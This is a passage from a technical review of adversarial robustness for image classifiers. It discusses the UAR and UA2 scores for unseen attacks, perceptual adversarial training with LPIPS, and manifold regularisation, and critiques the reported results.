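They chose the smallest budget so that a network trained on it would be about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network. They chose the largest so that it would either cause many errors even after adversarial training or change the images enough to confuse people. To show why the range of budgets matters, they also deliberately picked a lopsided subset of their results, in which the L1 and Elastic attacks looked stronger than they do over the full range.

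Even within a sensible range, doubling ε may make one attack much stronger and another only slightly stronger. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that don't depend on how quickly each attack gets stronger as ε increases.

One of these conclusions is that training on Elastic transfers badly. Training with a budget of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy under Elastic attacks of that size, but it lowered accuracy under all the other attack types. Accuracy under those other attacks fell throughout the range of test budgets, which a test at one budget could not have shown, so choosing different budgets within the range would not change the conclusion.

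Kang and colleagues also concluded that L2 training is slightly better than L∞ training. They compared training with L∞ budgets from 1 to 16 and L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800, all on the scale from 0 to 255. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others. Under each attack in the stronger half, the network trained with an L2 budget of 4,800 roughly matched or beat the L∞-trained network that did best under that attack.

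This result may not apply to the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. An L∞ perturbation that changes every value by 16/255 has an L2 length of about 6,200 in these large images, so the matching L2 budget of 4,800 is about three quarters of that. On CIFAR-10, the same proportion would pair the L∞ budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of about 1.3, but the usual L2 budget is only 0.5.

### How the UAR score works

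The second paper's score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a network with others that had the advantage of training on the test attack. For an attack A and a network M, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack at budget ε_k. ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the accuracy that training on the same attack achieves at that budget. A score near 100 on an unseen attack therefore means that the network performs about as well as one trained on that attack, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

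Each attack has six budgets of its own, chosen so that the reference accuracies cover a broadly similar range across attacks. The table gives three of the CIFAR-10 calibrations, including one for L1-JPEG, which limits the sum of coefficient changes. Each entry is a reference accuracy in per cent, with the budget in brackets.

| Budget | JPEG | L1-JPEG | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 89.7 (0.03125) | 91.4 (2) | 87.4 (0.125) |
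| Second | 87.0 (0.0625) | 88.1 (8) | 81.3 (0.25) |
| Third | 83.1 (0.125) | 80.2 (64) | 72.1 (0.5) |
| Fourth | 78.6 (0.25) | 68.9 (256) | 58.2 (1) |
| Fifth | 69.7 (0.5) | 56.3 (512) | 45.4 (2) |
| Largest | 35.4 (1) | 37.7 (1024) | 27.8 (8) |
| Sum of accuracies | 443.5 | 422.6 | 372.2 |

Comparing two attacks at a single pair of budgets can easily mislead. With JPEG at 0.03125 and Elastic at 8, the reference accuracies are 89.7% and 27.8%, so Elastic looks far stronger. With JPEG at 1 and Elastic at 0.125, they are 35.4% and 87.4%, so JPEG looks far stronger.

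Suppose that an L∞-trained network has 85%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 5% accuracy at the six JPEG budgets. These invented accuracies add up to 310, so the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100\times\frac{310}{443.5} \approx 69.9$$

This network would reach 84% of the reference accuracy if tested at a budget of 0.125 alone, but only 29% at 0.5. A tester could therefore report either good or poor transfer for the same network, depending on the budget chosen.

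UAR divides one sum by another, so budgets at which the reference networks are more accurate count for more. The smallest JPEG budget contributes 20% of the denominator and the largest 8%. If the formula averaged the six ratios instead, the example network would score 62.9.

A single score also doesn't show how accuracy changes with attack strength. A network with 51.7% accuracy at all six budgets would also score 69.9, but it would be much less accurate under mild attacks and about ten times as accurate under the strongest one. Someone choosing between these two networks would need to see the six accuracies.

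Calibration takes a lot of computation because it requires training networks against each attack at a range of budgets. Kang and colleagues therefore released their calibrated budgets for ten attacks, along with the ResNet-50 networks they had trained on ImageNet-100. Later researchers only need to run the attacks on their own network and look up the denominator.

### Scores on ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, stronger L∞ training eventually reduced robustness to other attacks. The average UAR over unseen attacks was 42.2 for the network trained at 8/255 and 31.8 for the one trained at 32/255.

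L2 training reached a mean of 50.7, which fits the first paper's finding, but even this is only about half of what training on each attack achieves. The results changed little when Kang and colleagues reran part of the comparison with new random seeds, and separately with 50 attack steps instead of 200.

Training on two types of attack together raised the best mean score only to 50.9. One reason is overfitting. A ResNet-50 trained on both L∞ at 8/255 and Elastic at 4 pixels correctly labelled about 90% of the attacked training images, but only 47% of new images under L∞ and 44% under Elastic. A larger network, ResNet-101, did only 2 points better on each.

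This matches what Tramèr and Boneh had seen in their multi-attack networks on CIFAR-10.

Kang and colleagues also tested their networks on ordinary image corruptions. Networks trained on JPEG attacks handled noise better than those trained on norm-bounded attacks, while training on Elastic attacks made networks more vulnerable to noise. Nearly every adversarially trained network was less accurate than the undefended one on images with added fog or changed brightness or contrast. The researchers were surprised by the brightness and contrast results because each of these corruptions has only one adjustable setting.

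### JPEG, Snow and Gabor on CIFAR-10

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks against five of Kang and colleagues' attacks, none of which the networks had trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Adversarial training and TRADES both used L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. L2-JPEG limits the Euclidean length of the change to the JPEG coefficients.

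| Training | JPEG | L2-JPEG | L1-JPEG | Gabor | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 46.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| TRADES | 42.5 | 30.0 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 8.5 |
| Int2 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |

L∞ training raises accuracy against the JPEG attack from 0% to 46%. It helps much less against Snow, where accuracy reaches 11.5%, and Gabor, where an ordinary network already has 12.5%. It also helps less as the JPEG attacker is allowed to concentrate the change in fewer coefficients. Similarly, among norm-bounded attacks on pixels, L∞-trained networks are weakest against L1.

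Int2 is Boopathy and colleagues' own defence. It uses class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the network's score for a label. Each training step computes an L∞ perturbation that raises the classification loss, then penalises the network for how much the perturbation changes its maps. The network otherwise trains on clean images.

Int2 has almost the same accuracy as adversarial training under the JPEG attack, so this protection does not depend on minimising the classification loss on attacked images. But an older penalty of this kind, which stabilises a different measure of pixel importance called integrated gradients, left the network with 0% accuracy under all three JPEG attacks unless training also included an adversarial loss.

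These figures come from a network with only three convolutional layers, tested on 200 images. At 46% accuracy, the sampling error is about 7 points in either direction, enough to explain the differences between adversarial training, TRADES and Int2 under the plain JPEG attack. It is much too small to explain the gap between 46% under JPEG and 11.5% under Snow.

These results don't show that Snow is generally more dangerous than JPEG for L∞-trained networks. In Croce and Hein's later tests, described above, an L∞-trained WideResNet was far less accurate under JPEG than under Snow. The two studies used different networks and probably different attack budgets, and each gives only one accuracy per attack. UAR was meant to solve this problem, but neither set of results uses it.

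### Objections to UAR

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily see the changes produced by the largest budgets in UAR. By the rough estimate given earlier for JPEG at quality 50, the attack at ε = 1 changes a typical brightness value by about 64/255, eight times the usual L∞ budget. A classifier's error on such an image is less alarming if people also struggle to classify it. Visible changes can still matter, because an attacker trying to get a picture past an automatic filter may not care whether people notice them. The UAR formula also gives the largest budget little weight.

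The opposite problem arises at the small end. By the same estimate, the JPEG attack at ε = 0.03125 changes no brightness value by more than about 6/255, which keeps it inside the L∞ ball of 8/255. This version of the attack is not really unseen for a network trained on that ball, yet it has the largest weight of the six. Some of an L∞-trained network's JPEG score may therefore reflect robustness to the attack it was trained on.

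Another objection is that Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks one wrong label at random and tries to make the network choose it. A cat is usually easier to pass off as a dog than as a truck, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should fool the network more often. The raw accuracies therefore probably overestimate worst-case robustness.

Targeted attacks are useful on ImageNet because it includes many similar dog breeds, and an untargeted attack could succeed just by swapping one breed for another. UAR uses targeted attacks on the networks in both its numerator and its denominator, so some of the bias from targeting cancels out.

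The score's dependence on reference networks is harder to remove. The JPEG reference accuracy falls from 69.7% to 35.4% when the budget doubles from 0.5 to 1, a much steeper drop than at smaller budgets. The attack may become much stronger at that point, or training may have gone badly. If better training had raised the 35.4% to 55%, the example network's score would fall only from 69.9 to 66.9. But if every reference accuracy were 10 points higher, the same network would score 61.6.

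The second case is realistic because adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2019. On RobustBench, the best L∞ accuracy at 8/255 is now about 30 points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. A modern network could score close to or above 100 against the old references because it is larger and was trained on more data, yet still be far weaker against an unseen attack than a modern network trained on that attack. The score would need new reference networks from time to time to stay meaningful.

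### The 2023 revision

A 2023 revision of the second paper, with Max Kaufmann as its first author, replaced UAR with a simpler score called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2):

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

This is the plain average of network f's accuracy over a set of attacks **A**, each at one fixed budget ε_A. It needs no reference networks. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high budgets for each attack and mostly report results at the medium budgets. They also moved the main benchmark from ImageNet-100 to the full ImageNet and added a smaller version, CIFAR-10-UA.

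The set of available attacks grew to 19, none of them norm-bounded in pixel space. UA2 uses eight. JPEG, Elastic, Gabor and Snow remain from 2019, and four are new:

- Wood multiplies the image by a pattern of rings;
- Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars;
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons;
- Pixel averages the colours within blocks.

Defenders may not train on these eight, but they can use the other attacks to tune their methods.

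Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognise the attacked images. Raters chose the correct label for 95.4% of clean ImageNet pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the main exception, at 80.2%. This largely answers the objection about visible changes for the medium budgets on ImageNet. However, the task was multiple choice, and the options in the sample question (an apple, a pretzel, a pufferfish and a saxophone) are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10 pictures have only about a fiftieth as many pixels, so the same kind of damage might hide more of what they show.

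The table gives results, in per cent, for WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10-UA. The last two networks were trained on 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 86.1 | 41.5 |
| L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L∞, 4/255, synthetic data | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| L2, 0.5, synthetic data | 95.2 | 51.2 |

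Norm-bounded training transfers to these attacks, since L∞ training raises the average from 7.4% to 41.5%. L2 training does somewhat better, as it did on ImageNet-100. The networks trained on synthetic data are about as robust to unseen attacks as the one trained with Meta Noise Generation, which learns to generate training noise covering several norms. They are also more accurate on clean images. But their training budgets were half as large as those of the ordinary L∞ and L2 networks, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

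Kaufmann and colleagues write that Meta Noise Generation raises UA2 to 51.1%, from 21.4% for what they call the best norm-bounded baseline. That baseline is an L2-trained network with 95.5% clean accuracy, almost as high as an ordinary network's, so its adversarial training was probably very weak. An L∞-trained network in the same comparison scores 39.8%, and the gain over that network is 11.3 points.

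On ImageNet, the revision again recommends L2 training over L∞ training, but the results for individual attacks support this less strongly than the average does. The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
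| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

The L2-trained network's advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the averages would be 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2 training. Kaleidoscope defeats all three networks almost completely, so it hardly affects their ranking. A plain average is simpler than UAR but lacks its correction, which was designed to put attacks on a comparable scale.

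L∞ training raises accuracy by 17.6 points under Wood and 15.5 under Snow, but by only 7.4 under Elastic and 4.9 under Pixel. This also complicates the frequency explanation of robustness, which holds that L∞ training mainly teaches networks to ignore fine detail. Kaufmann and colleagues found that Wood and Snow mostly change low frequencies, while Elastic and Pixel introduce high-frequency changes, so under that explanation the gains should be largest against Elastic and Pixel.

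DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest ImageNet score in the revision's main comparison, 27.7%. That score may be too high, because the UA2 attacks all rely on PGD. Under L∞ attacks of 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD but 0.0% against two of the stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare results with AutoAttack, although AutoAttack covers only norm-bounded perturbations.

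## Training on perceptual distance instead of a norm, 2020–2021

UAR measured each attack in its own units. Laidlaw and colleagues instead looked for a single distance that would measure all attacks on the same scale, so that they could train a classifier against every small change at once. They called the method perceptual adversarial training (PAT).

Their argument starts from what people can see. Let d\* be how different two images look to a person and ε\* the largest difference that still goes unnoticed. The perceptual threat model for an image x then contains every changed image x̃ with

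$$d^*(x,\tilde x)\le \varepsilon^*$$

Mild L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks lie almost entirely within the set of image changes that people can't see. A classifier that resisted every change in this set would therefore resist almost all of these attacks, along with invisible attacks that nobody has invented yet. Patch attacks fall outside the set because people can see a patch even when it doesn't change what the picture shows.

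Norms are a poor substitute for d\*, because attacks that are equally hard to see can have very different norms. Enlarging a norm ball to cover them all isn't practical, as the half-pixel warp showed. Nobody can compute d\*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with LPIPS, which gave their five types of attack much more similar distances than norms did.

### How LPIPS measures distance

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, passes both images through an image classifier and compares the network's internal activations. At layer l, the network produces a grid of w_l by h_l positions with a list of channel values at each one. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, giving ĝ_l(x), then divides by the square root of the number of positions so that large layers don't dominate:

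$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2$$

The original LPIPS also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because LPIPS works well without them.

The scaling lets us interpret the distance as an angle. Two lists of length 1 with an angle θ between them have a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ. LPIPS uses five layers of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, so the squared LPIPS distance is 10 × (1 − average cosine). A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.975, or an angle of about 13 degrees, and a distance of 1 to about 26 degrees. The activations are never negative, so the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2.

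Any convolutional classifier can supply the activations. A self-bounded attack uses the classifier under attack, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate network, usually AlexNet. Distances in the two cases are not directly comparable, because AlexNet tends to give larger distances than a ResNet-50.

### Attacks within an LPIPS bound

An LPIPS ball has no simple shape, so PGD's usual steps and projections don't work. Laidlaw and colleagues built two replacements. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) treats the network as linear for one small step. If g is the gradient of the loss and J the matrix of derivatives of φ, the best step solves

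$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \;\text{ subject to }\; \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta, \qquad\text{so}\quad \delta^*\propto (J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

The attack thus mainly makes changes that raise the loss without moving the activations much. Suppose that two colour values affect the loss equally, but the second moves the activations three times as far as the first, and in a perpendicular direction. The best step then changes the first value nine times as much as the second.

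For a CIFAR-10 image, JᵀJ has more than 9 million entries. PPGD avoids inverting it by running five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which requires only matrix-vector products. If the image leaves the LPIPS ball, PPGD moves it back with an approximate projection based on Newton's method.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

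Here L is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs gradient ascent. If the resulting image lies outside the ball, LPA multiplies λ by 10 and runs the ascent again, up to λ = 100. It then projects any image still outside back onto the ball.

### The human study

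Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible the attacks were on ImageNet-100. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then judged whether the two images were the same. When the images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

The table shows how often participants said an attacked image looked different from the original, with the budget in brackets. The last column gives the attack's success rate at the medium budget against a network trained on that type of attack.

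| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget | Success, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) | 44.3% |
| L2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) | 68.6% |
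| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) | 98.4% |

LPA is by far the most effective attack relative to how visible it is. At a budget of 0.5, it nearly always succeeds, but people notice it in only about a quarter of image pairs.

The average LPIPS distance of each attack, computed with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack. The paper reports about 14,000 judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues give 21,000 in their slides, which fits better with the roughly 1,000 judgements they report for each of the 21 combinations of attack and budget.

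The correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because plain L2 distance already reaches 0.88, according to the slides. With only 21 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.98. Each attack also appears at three budgets, and within one attack almost any reasonable distance will rise with visibility.

Individual rows also show that image pairs with equal LPIPS distances do not always look equally different. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, though PPGD may not have reached that limit. At the medium budgets, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as similarly visible, people noticed a recolouring attack in 42% of pairs and an L∞ attack in 11%.

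### Perceptual adversarial training

PAT keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but changes the set of allowed images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{ce}}(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\Big]$$

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss. The PAT-self version computes LPIPS distance using the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training. The PAT-AlexNet version uses a fixed AlexNet instead.

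A full LPA at every training step would take too long, so PAT uses a shortcut called Fast-LPA. It makes a single ten-step run, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection, so some training images fall outside the nominal bound. With self-bounding, Fast-LPA needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for PGD. To protect clean accuracy, PAT attacks only the training images that the network labels correctly.

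### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in different ways and tested them against L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, L2 attacks with a budget of 1, the two perceptual attacks with a budget of 0.5, and StAdv and ReColorAdv at their default settings. They used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and union accuracy is accuracy against the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks combined.

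| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| TRADES (L∞) | 84.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
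| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All four, random | 85.2 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| All four, average | 86.8 | 14.7 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| All four, maximum | 84.0 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 21.2 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
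| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 26.6 | 9.8 |

The L∞-trained network is more accurate under the recolouring attack ReColorAdv (54.5%) than under the L∞ attack it was trained to resist (49.0%). In the human study, people noticed recolouring at its standard budget of 0.06 about as often as L∞ noise at 8/255, so the comparison seems reasonably fair. However, the L∞ figure comes from AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, while *perceptual-advex*, the code that Laidlaw and colleagues released, tests recolouring on CIFAR-10 with a single 100-step attack. A stronger recolouring attack might narrow the gap or reverse it.

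The other attacks reduce this network's accuracy much more. Its accuracy is only 19.2% under the L2 attack, partly because the budget is twice the usual 0.5. It falls to 4.8% under StAdv and 0% under LPA.

Compared with L∞ training, L2 training raises accuracy under L2 attacks by 28.6 points and lowers accuracy under L∞ attacks by 9.5 points, but it hardly helps against warping (StAdv). Training on StAdv or on recolouring (ReColorAdv) gives almost no protection against the norm-bounded attacks. The network trained on ReColorAdv has 0.0% accuracy under StAdv.

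PAT-AlexNet has the best union accuracy, 27.8%, although it never trained on any of the four attacks. Most of its advantage over norm-bounded training comes from StAdv, where it reaches 64.5%. PAT-self is barely ahead of maximum training in union accuracy, at 21.9% compared with 21.4%, and slightly behind on clean images. Its main advantages over maximum training are that it trains in a quarter of the time and doesn't need a list of attacks in advance.

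Both versions of PAT resist recolouring better than the network trained on it, and PAT-AlexNet is also more accurate than the StAdv specialist under StAdv. The specialists' training budgets seem to have been too small. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled them, accuracy rose to 76.1% under StAdv and 81.2% under ReColorAdv, well above PAT. But these specialists' union accuracies were still only 0.2% and 0.0%.

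The paper's summary of robustness to unseen attacks exaggerates PAT's lead. It reports a mean accuracy of 25.3% for L2 training and 48.5% for PAT-AlexNet. The first figure matches the table only if it includes LPA, which the L2-trained network almost never withstands. The second leaves LPA out, because PAT trains on a version of it. Over the same four attacks (L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv), the averages are 37.2% for L2 training, 41.2% for average training and 48.5% for PAT-AlexNet. PAT still has the best average, but its lead over L2 training is 11.3 percentage points rather than 23.2.

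### Manifold regularisation

Manifold regularisation gets a union accuracy of 21.2% without any adversarial training. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, train on clean images and add penalties that keep the network stable around each one. They draw a random perturbation ρ in which every colour value changes by exactly +8/255 or −8/255, then compare the network's behaviour at two opposite corners of the L∞ ball:

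$$L(f(x),y)+\gamma_I\,\|f(x+\rho)-f(x-\rho)\|_2^2+\gamma_H\,H(x+\rho,\,x-\rho)$$

The first penalty discourages the two outputs from differing. The second, H, discourages the network's ReLU units from switching on or off between the corners, so that the network stays close to linear in between. For a unit with inputs a and b at the two corners, the penalty is based on

$$|\tanh(8a)-\tanh(8b)|$$

If the input moves from 0.2 to 0.6, the unit stays on and this difference is 0.08. If it moves the same distance down, to −0.2, the unit switches off and the difference is 1.84.

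Both penalties matter. With the output penalty alone, clean accuracy fell to 34.7%. With the switching penalty alone, clean accuracy was 90.2%, but accuracy under PGD was only 24.9%. With both, clean accuracy was 70.0%, and accuracy was 40.5% under PGD and 36.9% under AutoAttack. Jin and Rinard trained this network in 3 hours on one GPU and estimate that standard PGD training would take 80 hours.

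In a linear classifier, the penalty on random corners of the L∞ ball also helps against L2 attacks. If the weights are w, the scores at the two corners differ by 2w·ρ, and the average square of that difference is 4ε² times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty therefore keeps the L2 norm of the weights small, which limits how much an L2 attacker can change the score. The same effect may explain why the network has 43.4% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, more than twice the L∞-trained network's 19.2%.

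The network trained with manifold regularisation has almost the same clean accuracy as PAT-AlexNet. Its accuracy is 8 points higher under L∞ attacks and 10 points higher under L2 attacks, but much lower under StAdv and PPGD. Under LPA it scores 9.1%, against 9.8% for PAT-AlexNet. PPGD, elsewhere the weaker of the two attacks, reduces its accuracy to 8.7%, so LPA evidently missed some perturbations within the same bound, and the network's true accuracy must be lower than 9.1%.

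### JPEG attacks on ImageNet-100

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the JPEG attack on ImageNet-100, not on CIFAR-10. There they used the medium budgets from the human study, including 0.125 for JPEG and 4/255 for L∞. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and union accuracy includes JPEG.

| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
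| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 0.5 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| StAdv | 77.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| All five, random | 78.6 | 0.9 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| PAT-self | 72.6 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 1.6 |

L∞ training protects little against the JPEG attack, leaving 10.8% accuracy, while L2 training leaves 56.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues later found a similar gap on the full ImageNet. One likely reason is that JPEG's cosine transform preserves the L2 norm of a change but not its largest single value, which is what the L∞ norm measures. Many small coefficient changes can therefore add up to a large change at one pixel without greatly increasing the L2 norm.

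Against JPEG attacks, PAT does no better than L2 training, at 53.0% and 55.9%, so resisting them doesn't require a perceptual distance. PAT's higher union accuracy comes mainly from its higher accuracy against warping and recolouring attacks.

Recolouring is also more damaging in this table than on CIFAR-10. It lowers the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 37.5%, compared with 55.7% under L∞. The recolouring budget is still 0.06, but the L∞ budget has fallen from 8/255 to 4/255, and people notice the smaller perturbation much less often. Which attack does more damage to an L∞-trained network may therefore depend largely on the budgets, though the images and networks also differ.

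### The cost in clean and L∞ accuracy

On CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet's clean accuracy is 15.2 points lower than the L∞-trained network's, and its accuracy under L∞ attack is 20.3 points lower. It is therefore a poor choice for anyone who expects only L∞ attacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 variants, PAT's gains and losses depend heavily on the strength of the training attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

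| Version of PAT | Clean | L∞ | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, bound 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Self, bound 0.5, with projection | 83.9 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Self, bound 0.4 | 84.1 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Self, bound 0.5, attacking all images | 74.5 | 29.8 | 56.6 | 26.8 | 6.5 |
| AlexNet, bound 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| AlexNet, bound 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

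Adding the projection that Fast-LPA omits cuts union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%, about the same as TRADES. PAT-self's good result therefore depends on training images that exceed its stated bound. Lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.4 has almost the same effect. Both changes sharply reduce accuracy against StAdv and slightly raise accuracy against L∞ attacks.

The network used to measure distance seems to matter less. PAT-self comes close to PAT-AlexNet when it attacks every training image instead of only those the network labels correctly, though both then have low clean accuracy. PAT's advantage shrinks at higher clean accuracy. One variant, which keeps λ fixed during training, has 85.1% clean accuracy and 8.1% union accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 4.6% for TRADES. PAT improves the trade-off somewhat, but most of the gain in the main table comes with a loss of clean accuracy.

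PAT also does slightly better on the ordinary corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much each corruption increases a network's error, relative to the increase for AlexNet. The average is 0.49 for PAT-AlexNet, 0.54 for L2 training and 0.57 for L∞ training. This score subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it does not account for PAT-AlexNet making about twice as many clean errors as the other two.

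### Budgets that people have not checked on CIFAR-10

The human study used ImageNet-100 photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so it did not test whether 8/255 in L∞, 1 in L2 and the default warp look equally different on a 32-pixel image. The correlation of 0.94 also came from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, while *perceptual-advex* computes LPIPS for CIFAR-10 with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10.

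By this CIFAR-10 LPIPS distance, the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples lie an average of 1.13 from their originals, more than twice the limit of 0.5 for the perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA. The perceptual attacks do more damage within that smaller distance, so a larger LPIPS budget does not explain their strength.

PAT-AlexNet's result under LPA is therefore rather disappointing. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a bound of 1, but LPA at half that bound reduces its accuracy to 9.8%. If training had come close to minimising the worst-case loss, the network should have done much better. Fast-LPA probably misses many of the worst perturbations, since it takes only ten steps and doesn't search for the best λ.

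Even LPA gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that common attacks return a perturbation without checking how good it is. Their solver works with almost any differentiable distance and reports whether the perturbation stays within its limit and whether further small steps could still raise the loss. Such checks matter because, in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet-100, changing only PPGD's projection method lowered a PAT-trained network's accuracy under that attack from 45.2% to 28.7%.

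Liang and colleagues also found that different distances, losses and solvers produce perturbations with different patterns. They argue that training with one distance may protect a network only against the patterns that appeared in training. This concern applies to PAT as much as to L∞ training.

### Attacks on the distance itself

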